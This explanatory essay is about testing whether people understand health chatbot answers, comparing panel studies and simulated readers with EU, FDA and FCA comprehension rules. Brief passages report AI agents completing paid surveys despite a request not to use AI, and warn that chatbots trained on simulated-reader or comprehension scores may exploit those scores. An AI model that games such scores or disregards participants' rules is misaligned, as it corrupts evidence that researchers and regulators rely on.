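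People also repeat themselves because the chatbot has misunderstood them. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes 15 people who asked chatbots about health. Seven had to guess which part of their message had caused the problem and try new wording. Five said the replies kept returning to the same point however often they rephrased.

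Suppose 300 of 1,000 readers misunderstand the acetaminophen reply. Most don't notice, and only 30 ask again. Of the 700 who understood it, 35 also ask again to make sure. A developer who counted repeated questions to detect misunderstanding would find 65 people, more than half of whom had understood, and would miss 270 of the 300 who had not.

Chat logs are more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. If a developer randomly gives half its users a new version and those users repeat questions about doses less often than the other half, the new replies may be clearer, or they may sound so confident that people stop checking. To find out which, the developer would need to test whether some of the users understood the replies.

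### Checks inside the chatbot

A short check could gather evidence from some of the 270 people who never ask again. After the acetaminophen reply, the chatbot might ask the earlier test question about when Sam can take more tablets. Unlike a panel member, the user asked for the reply and has a reason to read it.

Satisfaction ratings are quicker to collect than comprehension tests but can miss differences in understanding. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomized trial in which some patients could ask GPT-3 about a heart procedure and others had the usual consent discussion with a physician. The groups were about equally satisfied, but the chatbot group understood the risks significantly better.

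Many users would skip a comprehension check, and those who take it may not be typical. If 700 of 1,000 people understood a reply, and 10% of them take the check but only 3% of the other 300 do, the developer will see 70 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. That suggests 89% of readers understood, when the true figure is 70%. Comparing two versions would be safer, as long as the same kinds of people skip the check in both.

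Some people will dislike being quizzed. Seven studies in *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* used teach-back when sending patients home. Patients understood and remembered more but were less satisfied, and patients in one study found the method "condescending." A chatbot could say that it is checking how clearly it explained something, and let people decline.

OpenAI also wouldn't need to ask many users. ChatGPT gets health questions from 230 million people a week, so a check shown to one in 10,000 of them would reach 23,000 people. If a tenth of those answered, OpenAI would have 2,300 results.

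### Chatbots that use teach-back

A chatbot could go further and ask users to explain the answer in their own words. To do this well, it would have to recognize wrong explanations. Sun, Xu and colleagues tested this kind of scoring at a hospital in Lanzhou, China, in *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*. They first recorded 30 volunteers reciting health information and compared ChatGPT's scores with those of three senior nurses. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.72 when ChatGPT worked from transcripts and 0.87 when it worked from the recordings.

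A trial published in March 2026 randomly assigned 180 patients to one of three groups. Staff taught the first group in the usual way. The second group listened to AI-generated recordings in a copy of their doctor's voice, and the third listened to AI-generated recordings in a copy of their own voice. Patients then recited what they had learned, and ChatGPT calculated the share of key points they got right.

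The averages were 73% with usual teaching, 87% with the doctor's voice and 93% with the patient's own voice. The two recorded versions had the same content, so the patients' own voices seem to have helped. The advantage over usual teaching is harder to explain, because professionals had also tailored the recordings to each patient's education and job. The results also call for some caution because the paper's tables describe the patients as having lung cancer, although most had heart, lung or digestive diseases.

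In the procedure that Sun and colleagues describe, ChatGPT does not correct a mistake and ask again, so it covers only part of teach-back. The procedure also rewards recitation, which can hide a misunderstanding, as it did for many of Davis's patients.

In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, NoteAid-Chatbot, to teach people about their hospital discharge notes. It talked to GPT-4o-mini, which played a patient who hadn't seen the note. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test, and its score became the chatbot's reward. During training, the scores rose while the chatbot's messages became shorter and had lower Flesch-Kincaid grades.

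Thirteen students then played patients in 15-minute text conversations. Those taught by the chatbot averaged 72% on the test, compared with 65% for those taught by other students and 75% for those taught by an expert. Each group had only four or five people. In a group of four, one person who scores 100% instead of 70% raises the average by 7.5 points, which is more than the 7-point gap between the chatbot's group and the student teachers' group. Jang and colleagues had too few people for a significance test, so the result shows little more than that the chatbot can hold such a conversation.

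An earlier system, PaniniQA, wrote questions about a patient's discharge note and checked the answers. In *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai (2026) propose AI teach-back for dental patients, but acknowledge that their evidence comes from outside dentistry. A chatbot that explains, listens, corrects and asks again still seems to be mostly a proposal, without a trial in patients.

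### What people did next

Comprehension matters in health mainly because people act on what they understand, so a developer could also ask users what they did. In the patient diaries used in *More than Decision Support*, a woman with gum disease wrote on the tenth day that she had prepared three questions for her dentist with a chatbot's help, about crown materials, chewing after the procedure and discoloration. The developer could send a follow-up message to ask whether she raised them and what the dentist said.

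After a chatbot gives advice on acetaminophen, its developer could ask users both how many tablets they took and how many they thought were safe, since some people knowingly exceed the limit.

Health outcomes depend on more than what people understood. Rosa and colleagues cite a study in which patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in the hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted within 30 days. *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* calls for more studies that measure readmissions and repeat operations directly, but a developer that relied on these outcomes alone could miss a gain in comprehension.

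Following up with users also creates privacy risks. Other people may see a message about a pregnancy test or an HIV drug on the user's phone. Users should be able to choose beforehand whether and how a developer contacts them, and the message needn't mention the subject.

### A panel study from start to finish

A panel gives the developer the most control. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot explains health matters better than the current one.

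Users could donate their conversation histories, as people did for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, so that the study starts with real questions. Researchers would draw 200 questions at random and remove names and other identifying details, but keep the typing errors and missing facts. One question might read, "my baby feels hot what can i give her."

Health professionals would write the test before either version answered. For each question, they would use clinical guidelines to list what the person needs to know. For the question about the hot baby, the list would include the warning about fever in babies under three months. A test question could then describe a feverish ten-week-old and ask what the parent should do. If one version leaves out the warning, its readers will probably do worse, which is the right result because the answer omitted something they needed to know.

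Guidroz and colleagues had at least two researchers review each of their questions, which is a sensible minimum. A language model could write first drafts of the questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes multiple-choice questions that GPT-4 wrote about consent forms for cancer trials. The questions agreed with human annotations more than 85% of the time, but GPT-4 made mistakes when it went beyond the text.

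Next, each version would answer every question once, and the researchers would save the replies. Physicians would check both sets for dangerous errors.

The researchers would then use a short test to recruit equal numbers of people with low, middle and high literacy. They couldn't rely on the usual online panels to supply enough weak readers. Of 99 people in one online study of discharge summaries, only eight had some high school education or less, and only one was 65 or older. Clinics, libraries and adult-education classes would be better places to recruit. Patients can be willing to take part. *Evaluating interactions of patients with large language models for medical information* asked urology patients to question a chatbot and rate its answers, and 292 of 300 completed the study.

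Testing convenient volunteers instead of the intended users can make a study nearly useless for this purpose. *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers* tested instructions meant for surgical patients on 38 health care workers. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) had five research staff rate a chatbot that explains studies to possible participants, and said that testing with actual participants was still to come.

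Researchers should group participants by language. Someone who reads Spanish well but English badly should take the test in Spanish, on replies the chatbot wrote in Spanish. Otherwise the researchers would mistake poor English for poor reading ability.

Each participant would first answer two test questions without seeing a reply, to measure what they already know. They would then read ten replies to other questions, five from each version, and answer one test question on each with the reply still on the screen. Software should assign the replies at random. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports that an AI-written letter led to better comprehension, but the researchers assigned people by whether their age was odd or even. Anyone who knows a person's age can predict their group, and so could influence who ends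 up in each one.

Multiple-choice questions suit most of this work, because Guidroz and colleagues found in a pilot study that paid participants often wrote answers too short to score. The researchers could also interview a smaller group and let some people talk freely with each version, since people who are shown a saved reply can't ask follow-up questions.

Finally, they would report each literacy group separately. An overall rise in scores from 50% to 54% could combine a rise from 65% to 73% among the strongest readers, a rise from 50% to 55% in the middle group and a fall from 35% to 34% among the weakest. In that case, the new version would not have helped the weakest readers, who most needed a clearer answer.

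### How many people would it take?

For two groups of people who each answer one question, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers in the two groups. The 7.85 reflects two common standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect the rise in Google's trial, from 44.3% to 48.2%, a study would need:

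n = 7.85 × (0.247 + 0.250) / 0.039² ≈ 2,600

Detecting a rise from 44% to 59% would take only about 170 people per group. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference a quarter as large takes roughly 16 times as many people.

Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but ten questions to one person tell researchers less than one question to each of ten people. A good reader tends to get most of them right and a poor reader most of them wrong. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, *m* questions per person multiply the number of people needed by:

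[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

People in Google's trial answered about 11 questions each, and the width of its confidence interval implies that ρ was roughly 0.15. With that value, the formula gives:

| Questions per person | People per group, 44.3% to 48.2% | People per group, 44% to 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 170 |
| 5 | 820 | 55 |
| 10 | 600 | 40 |
| 20 | 490 | 33 |

Asking each person five questions instead of one reduces the number of people needed far more than asking 20 instead of ten. Even with unlimited questions, detecting the smaller rise would take nearly 400 people per group.

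The panel study above needs fewer people because everyone reads replies from both versions, so differences in reading skill largely cancel out. It could detect a rise of 3.9 points with about 440 people in total, while a study that split people into two groups would need 600 in each.

However, those calculations apply only to the particular questions in the test. A new version might explain fevers better and drug doses worse. If the gain has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the choice of questions alone gives a 20-question study a margin of error of about 4.4 points, however many people take part. With 200 questions, it is about 1.4 points.

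A study with 200 questions and 600 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting the rise within one literacy group, allowing for both sources of error. Covering three groups would require 1,800 people. Paying them $15 an hour for half an hour each would cost $13,500, before platform fees, test writing and the extra work of finding weak readers. Showing that one group gained four points more than another would require roughly twice as many people in each group.

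### Simulated readers

Developers could avoid most of this cost if a language model could stand in for the readers. Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their trial with models in place of the participants. Each simulated user received a scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran 300 conversations, ten for each combination of chatbot and scenario.

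The simulated users chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 44.2% and under 34.5% for real users. Their choices were also far too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right service or none did.

The simulation barely showed which scenarios were hard for real users, and scoring everyone 15 points too high would not by itself explain that. When simulated users did 10 points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, real users did only 2 to 3 points better on average, and for one of the chatbots that difference could easily have been due to chance. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship to the real ones.

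*Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compared simulated readers with real ones. The researchers recruited 99 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person read three of four hospital discharge summaries and answered ten questions about each one. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same questions while playing people of different ages, genders and levels of education.

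All four models tended to overestimate how easily people could find information, especially in the longer summaries. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated it the most. On three of the summaries, it nearly always answered that it had found facts such as the diagnosis, while 54% to 87% of people said that the summary didn't provide them or that they didn't know. On questions of this kind, Sonnet 4.5's most common answer matched people's most common answer 24% of the time, compared with 83% for Opus 4.6.

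These questions asked people whether they could identify a fact, and the researchers didn't check whether they had identified it correctly. Where Sonnet 4.5 and the participants disagreed, the participants may have missed something in the summary, or the model may have inferred something that wasn't clearly there. One of the largest mismatches may be partly due to the answer format, which let people select several options. When asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, Sonnet 4.5 always chose "all of the above", while people's choices divided almost equally among fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. Many people may have ticked all three instead of "all of the above".

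The errors went in both directions. When Sonnet 4.5 played someone with little education, it tended to rate the summaries as less clear than people with little education did. On three of the four summaries, those people most often chose "very clear". They may have been overconfident, but a simulated reader should reproduce that too. A developer therefore couldn't correct the simulation by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

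Instructions can make a model's answers more like people's. When Ma and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to explain a person's likely reasoning before answering, its answers about one summary came much closer to people's. The same instruction hardly changed GPT-5.2's answers. Newer models may match people more closely, but a developer would have to show this for the particular model and prompt it uses.

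Researchers could use the results of a panel study to test a simulation of chatbot users. They would adjust the simulation on half of the 200 questions, then use it to predict the results for the other half. The most important test is whether the simulation correctly predicts which version of a reply people understand better. It should also predict which questions are hard and which wrong answers people choose, separately for each literacy group.

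Even a perfect simulation couldn't match a small panel exactly, because people differ from one another. Ma and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly dividing their participants into two random halves and measuring how much the halves' answers differed. On the questions about information, people's most common answers differed between halves by about 0.3 to 0.5 steps on the answer scale, depending on the group. The models' answers differed from people's by about 0.6 to 1.0 steps. If a simulation matched one half as closely as the other half did, it would be good enough to replace many routine tests.

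Until then, simulated readers are better for finding bad replies than for approving good ones. If a simulated reader that usually overestimates what people understand can't find the daily limit in a reply, many people probably won't find it either, but if it can, the developer still has to ask people. A developer that trains a chatbot on simulated scores, as Jang and colleagues did, should also repeat the human test afterward, since the chatbot may have learned what works only on the simulated reader.

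### Participants who answer with AI

Paid participants may use a chatbot to answer. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a survey about drones and recorded what people copied and pasted (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using AI, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

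If participants use AI to answer the questions, this could hide a real improvement in comprehension. If 8% of them use an AI that answers every question correctly, a rise from 44.3% to 48.2% shrinks only slightly, to a rise from 48.8% to 52.3%. If 84% do, the rise shrinks to about 0.6 points.

Xu and Malkin found that people suspected of using AI did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question. Only 67% of them answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although current chatbots got it right. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. They also took no less time than the others, so researchers can't assume that AI use will show up as suspiciously high scores or fast completion.

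When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the share suspected of using it fell from four in 50 to none, which could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly because many people then gave irrelevant or one-word answers. The researchers recommend asking people not to use AI, asking again at the end whether they did, and recording when they paste text. Recording keystrokes reduces participants' privacy, particularly if they are writing about their own illnesses, so a study should collect only what it needs and tell participants what it records.

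AI agents that fill in web pages by themselves are a newer problem. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three agents to complete a survey. Google's agent always refused. Anthropic's completed some versions but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request to answer without AI, while Perplexity's still finished 7 of 30 attempts. Agents have developed quickly since then. The surest protection is to test some participants in person and compare their results with those collected online. A panel that recruits in clinics and libraries could do this anyway.

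### Models that change before the results come out

Bean and colleagues published their study in 2026, more than a year after they finished collecting data. By then, developers had replaced the chatbots in the study. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026, describes a trial that ran from February 2024 to March 2025.

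In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues collected 2,400 conversations in under eight weeks, even though technical failures forced them to replace 98 participants whose chatbots hadn't responded. Most of the delay in releasing the results came from analysis and publication. A developer could report results within weeks and make the full data available for others to check.

The developer could also reuse most of the panel study. The professionals wrote the test from the users' questions and clinical guidelines, so it would work for any chatbot's replies, and each new version of the chatbot would need only new replies and new readers. Some of the test questions would have to stay secret so that later models couldn't be trained on them. The developer should also rerun some of the old replies each time, to check that a higher score comes from the new chatbot and not from more skilled readers.

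## Should evidence of understanding be required?

Panel studies like this are currently voluntary for developers. Regulators already require drug companies and financial firms to gather similar evidence about some of what they write for the public, and experience with those rules suggests how a requirement for AI answers might work.

### Leaflets, labels and loan letters

EU law requires the leaflet in a box of medicine to reflect consultations with the kinds of people who will use it, to ensure it is "legible, clear and easy to use." The law doesn't specify a method, but the European Commission's *Guideline on the readability of the labelling and package leaflet* (2009) describes one. Companies still use it, and *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from Croatia's drug regulator, HALMED, refers them to it.

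An interviewer meets at least 20 people, one at a time, for up to 45 minutes each. The participants should resemble the medicine's future users, and they can't be doctors, nurses or pharmacists. Each person gets the leaflet and usually answers 12 to 15 questions about the points that matter most, such as what to do after a missed dose. The interviewer words the questions differently from the leaflet, so people can't just match phrases. Participants have to find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and say what they would do.

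For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants should find the answer to each question, and 90% of those should understand it. This means 81% of all participants should both find and understand the answer, which the Commission treats as 16 people out of 20. The leaflet must reach this mark on every question, so a company can't offset a poor result on one question with a good result on another.

In the United States, the FDA sometimes requires a comprehension study before a company can sell a drug without a prescription. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends, but doesn't require, that the company choose the most important messages in advance and set a target for each based on its medical importance. Many of the questions describe a case. One of the FDA's examples gives a child's age and weight and asks how many teaspoons the mother should give.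 Another asks whether a man with diabetes can take the drug, and then asks why, because someone who guessed yes or no would be right half the time.

The FDA wants the share of people with low literacy in the study to match their share of American adults, and their results to be reported separately. It tells companies to test literacy directly, because years of schooling are a poor substitute. A label passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. With a target of 80%, a study of 20 people would fail unless all 20 answered correctly. If 90% of the public would understand the message, the company would need about 110 participants to have an 80% chance of passing.

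UK financial firms face a broader rule with no pass mark. The Financial Conduct Authority's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty* requires firms to communicate in ways that customers are likely to understand and that equip customers to make informed decisions. Firms must test communications beforehand "where appropriate," which depends on the importance of the decision, the number of customers affected and the harm that misunderstanding could cause. They choose the test method, the participants and the standard.

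These rules cover every channel, so they would seem to apply to a bank's chatbot that explains a loan. They would not seem to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same explanation, unless the Duty applies to its developer. When firms deal with a customer one to one, they must also, where appropriate, ask whether the customer understands, though the answer shows only whether the customer thinks they do.

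### What 16 out of 20 can show

Suppose that 70% of all potential readers would understand a leaflet's warning about alcohol. On average, 14 of 20 participants would get it right, but some groups of 20 would do better by luck. If *p* is the share of all readers who would understand, the chance of a pass on that question is:

P(pass) = sum, for k = 16 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 20.

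| Share of all readers who would understand each point | Chance of passing on one point | Chance of passing on all 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 96% | 52% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 96% |

The last column assumes that results on different points are unrelated. But good readers tend to do well on all of them, so the chance of passing all 15 would be somewhat higher than the column shows.

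The test is strict with leaflets that are mediocre throughout, but it can miss a single bad point. If 95% of readers would understand each of 14 points but only 70% would understand the other one, which might be the overdose warning, the leaflet would still pass about 23% of the time.

The Commission also suggests testing people in groups of ten and amending the leaflet as needed until one group does well enough, then testing ten more. This is a sensible way to improve a leaflet, but a point can pass on a later try even if nobody has made it clearer. Suppose a company accepts eight correct answers out of ten and repeats the first stage until it gets them. An unchanged point that 70% of readers would understand then passes 38% of the time if the last ten people must also give eight correct answers, or 50% of the time if the company combines the last two groups and requires 16 out of 20.

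Twenty interviews are much better at finding faults. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a warning, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of 20 participants will. Asking that person what they thought it meant can help the company rewrite it. The Commission calls user testing a development tool.

A leaflet can also pass when a whole group of readers doesn't understand it. The Commission advises companies to try to include people who find written information difficult, but sets no separate standard for them. If four of the 20 participants have low literacy and all four misunderstand every point, the leaflet can still pass on the answers of the other 16.

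The 16 people who succeed can also differ from question to question. If four people miss each of 15 questions, the 20 participants make 60 mistakes, an average of three each, and possibly nobody understands the whole leaflet. *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet make it fit-for-purpose?* reports a similar result for a sheet for people considering a medical trial. The sheet reached the 16-person mark on 18 of 21 questions, but only three of the 20 participants answered all 21 correctly.

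### Texts that met the rules

The EU's testing rule seems to have helped. In *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, a project for the Commission, van Dijk, Monteiro and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research and consulted people who write, regulate and use leaflets. They report that people consider leaflets developed since the rule clearer and easier to use. But they found that the language was often still too complex, especially about doses, side effects, interactions and who should not take the medicine. Older people and people with low literacy had the most trouble. In its action plan, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2017) accepted these findings and proposed more rounds of testing.

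Van Dijk and colleagues identified two reasons why the leaflet patients receive can differ from the version tested. Companies need to test a leaflet in only one language, and translators sometimes turn its everyday wording back into formal language. Regulators also sometimes demand last-minute changes, which nobody then tests. A chatbot developer could create the same problem by testing replies only in English, or by changing the chatbot's instructions after the test.

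*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of drug information rules. In one, a leaflet that followed the Commission's design reached 16 correct answers out of 20 on only three of 15 points, while a version based on other design principles did so on eight. In another, readers of three leaflets that complied with EU rules found only 75% of the topics they looked for. They understood about 90% of what they found, or roughly 68% of all the topics, well short of 81%. Most of the loss came from topics readers didn't find, which suggests that shorter words alone would not have fixed these leaflets.

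Even wording that regulators recommend can mislead people. European leaflets have long described side effects as "common" or "rare," each standing for a range of frequencies. When researchers asked 120 people taking statins to estimate the risk of a "common" side effect, the average answer was 34%. With the equivalent number instead of the word, it was 8%. In a later trial of 339 people, using both the word and the number did not solve the problem. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, which draws on a national survey in England, found that people with less education and those who have trouble reading health material were more likely to overestimate their own risk. A participant could correctly tell an interviewer that a side effect is "common" and still overestimate the risk by a factor of four.

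American studies are larger, but high scores can hide serious gaps in understanding there too. Yang and colleagues describe a 710-person test of a label for naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The label met its targets for six of eight main messages, and 98% of participants understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81% got the full sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help right. A label for a contraceptive pill scored at least 95% on 10 of its 11 main messages, but 11% of participants missed the warning for people who have had a blood clot, whom the pill could seriously harm.

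### Why ask the same of AI developers?

Expert graders' clarity scores are only predictions about whether readers will understand, and users' ratings are weak evidence of understanding too. Yang and colleagues describe a leaflet study of 80 people in which readers liked having a section of key points at the top, but it didn't help them find or understand the information. A developer that relies on expert scores and user ratings could therefore miss a misunderstanding.

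The FCA's experience suggests that some companies will settle for weak evidence if a rule lets them. Its *Consumer understanding* (2026) reports on a September 2025 survey of 38 firms. Testing was often "superficial, one-off or poorly documented," and several firms treated sales or a lack of complaints as evidence that customers understood. Some firms did not test people with language needs or low financial skills. The FCA also saw little evidence that all firms checked results separately for different groups, and warned that overall figures can hide differences between groups.

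Those differences depend on the material, so nobody can work them out from the average. *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information* tested 375 people, 71% of whom had a college-level education. Those with inadequate health literacy understood fewer of the words on nonprescription labels than the other participants did, but the gap was smaller for prescription instructions and pictograms.

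Bean and colleagues make the most direct case for testing chatbots on people, recommending that developers, policymakers and regulators consider it before any deployment in healthcare. They would start with written scenarios, as in their own trial, and move to more realistic conditions once chatbots do well. A requirement copied from the EU's leaflet rules would cover only part of what they want, because participants would read finished answers. It would miss cases where users left out a symptom and the chatbot never gave the right answer.

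Official attention to AI answers has so far been limited. The FCA's 2026 review mentions chatbots as a way to guide customers, but its examples of comprehension testing involve letters, videos, calculators and web pages. OpenAI has made understandable answers a goal, but describes only physicians judging the answers.

### Objections to a requirement

Many people want a result and don't need an explanation. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula may only need the formula to work, and requiring proof that users understood it would make the chatbot worse for them. The drug rules avoid this problem by testing whether people can act appropriately. For example, people can pass a test on how many acetaminophen tablets to take without explaining how the drug relieves pain. An equivalent test for AI answers would cover only what users must know to carry out the advice or make the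 decision themselves.

Unlike leaflet readers, chatbot users can also ask follow-up questions. This is an advantage, but it didn't prevent poor results in the Oxford trial, where participants could send as many messages as they liked. People rarely ask about a warning they haven't noticed or a sentence they think they understand. But Bean and colleagues also saw users steer conversations away from a chatbot's mistakes, so a test without follow-up questions could make a chatbot look worse than it is. The fairest solution is to let some participants talk to the chatbot before they answer, and to compare them with people who see only its first reply.

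Testing takes time and money. An EU leaflet test takes at most 15 hours of interviews for the 20 main participants, and Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total. This is a small expense for a large developer, though preparing the scenarios and scoring the answers also takes work. The FCA lets small firms do less. One tested its arrears letters and renewal page every two weeks by phoning three to five customers. The FCA took a fall in repeat contacts as a sign that customers understood more. That is weak evidence, but the calls were a cheap way to find confusing passages.

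Testing in many languages is a bigger expense. OpenAI's physician reviewers cover 49 languages, and a panel of 600 readers in each would require nearly 30,000 people. A developer could start with full panels in the languages its users speak most and interview 20 people in each of the others. Those interviews would reveal common misunderstandings, but they couldn't detect a difference of a few points between versions.

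Delaying a release can also do harm if the new chatbot gives safer advice than the one it replaces. The FCA tells firms to consider whether sending urgent information matters more than testing it first. A rule for AI could likewise let a developer release a correction to dangerous advice immediately and test afterward how well people understand it.

A comprehension requirement might also encourage developers to leave out difficult but necessary details. The drug rules guard against this by having the company define the key points before the test, but that protects only the points on the list. According to van Dijk and colleagues, regulators require leaflets to contain so much that some readers give up. Adding every possible exception to the list would cause the same problem in AI answers. Health professionals would have to decide which omissions could hurt someone.

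Any pass mark gives companies a reason to make the test easier, much as training on comprehension scores could reward a chatbot for exploiting the questions. The Commission forbids easy or trivial questions and requires companies to submit the questionnaire and the answers. Sherwood, who assesses such submissions for Sweden's drug regulator, warns colleagues in *User test* about yes-or-no questions and questions that people can answer with "talk to your doctor," which sounds right whatever the leaflet contains. The FDA gives similar advice. Chatbots recommend seeing a doctor so often that a careless test could give nearly all of them a good score.

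An AI developer could also run several tests and publish only the one with the best results. Registering each test in advance and having someone outside the company choose the questions would both make this harder. The EU relies mainly on reviewing drug companies' tests afterward, since the companies usually write the questionnaires themselves or hire someone to do it.

Finally, nobody has shown that these requirements prevent injuries. None of the 27 studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed directly demonstrated fewer medication errors, harmful drug reactions, hospital stays or deaths. Most measured only what people found, understood or believed, so a benefit could exist without appearing in the evidence. But the FDA cautions that comprehension studies don't predict what people will do, and it uses separate studies to test that. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United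 States* reports that about 90% or more of people understood individual warnings on a label for the cholesterol drug lovastatin. Deciding whether a drug is suitable can be harder, because a person may have to combine several warnings with their own medical history. The case for requiring tests of AI answers therefore rests on finding misunderstandings, though it is reasonable to hope that this would also reduce harm.

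### Options short of a pass mark

Developers could be required to publish a comprehension score without having to reach a set level. They would report it separately from expert graders' scores for correctness. Besides the average, they would need to report the result for people with low literacy, the confidence interval and the scores on the most dangerous points, because the contraceptive label would have looked excellent on its average alone. Users and hospitals could then compare chatbots, provided that someone other than the developers set the questions. If each developer wrote its own test, the scores would mostly reflect how hard the tests were.

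Publication does not oblige anyone to fix anything. A regulator could go further by requiring tests, and perhaps a minimum score, only where a misunderstanding could cause serious harm. The FCA's criteria would transfer fairly well. Advice on drug doses, emergencies, loan terms and court deadlines would qualify, while recipes and film recommendations mostly would not. This limit would answer much of the objection about people who only want a result, and would concentrate the cost of testing where it is most useful.

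The stakes aren't always clear from the question. "Throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" looks routine until the user mentions a missed insulin injection. If developers tested only conversations that an automatic filter had marked as high-risk, they would miss cases like this. They should also test a random sample of ordinary health questions and have health professionals decide which facts could make each one dangerous.

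A third approach would let developers use cheaper substitutes for human testing, such as simulated readers or AI judges, if they regularly check the results against tests with people. The EU already allows something similar for medicine leaflets. A company can use the test results for one leaflet to support a similar one, which regulators call *bridging*, or test only part of a leaflet, which they call a *focus test*. An AI developer might test a major new model with a full panel of people, test only drug advice after changing how the chatbot gives doses, and rely on an AI judge for minor updates.

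The checks would need a lot of readers. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its AI judge can pick the clearer of two replies. If the judge is right 70% of the time, about 50 pairs of replies would probably be enough to show that it does better than a coin toss, as long as the developer knows which reply in each pair is clearer. To reliably detect a 15-point difference between two replies, the developer would need about 170 readers for each, or 17,000 answers for all 50 pairs. If each reader answered ten questions, that would mean 1,700 people. With fewer readers, some pairs would get the wrong label and the judge would look worse than it was.

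A large developer could afford this check once or twice a year and use the results for thousands of automatic comparisons in between. It should repeat the check sooner if it has trained the chatbot on the judge's scores. Small developers could share one secret set of tested replies. They would still have to test their own chatbots on some readers, since a judge that works well on one chatbot's replies may work badly on another's.
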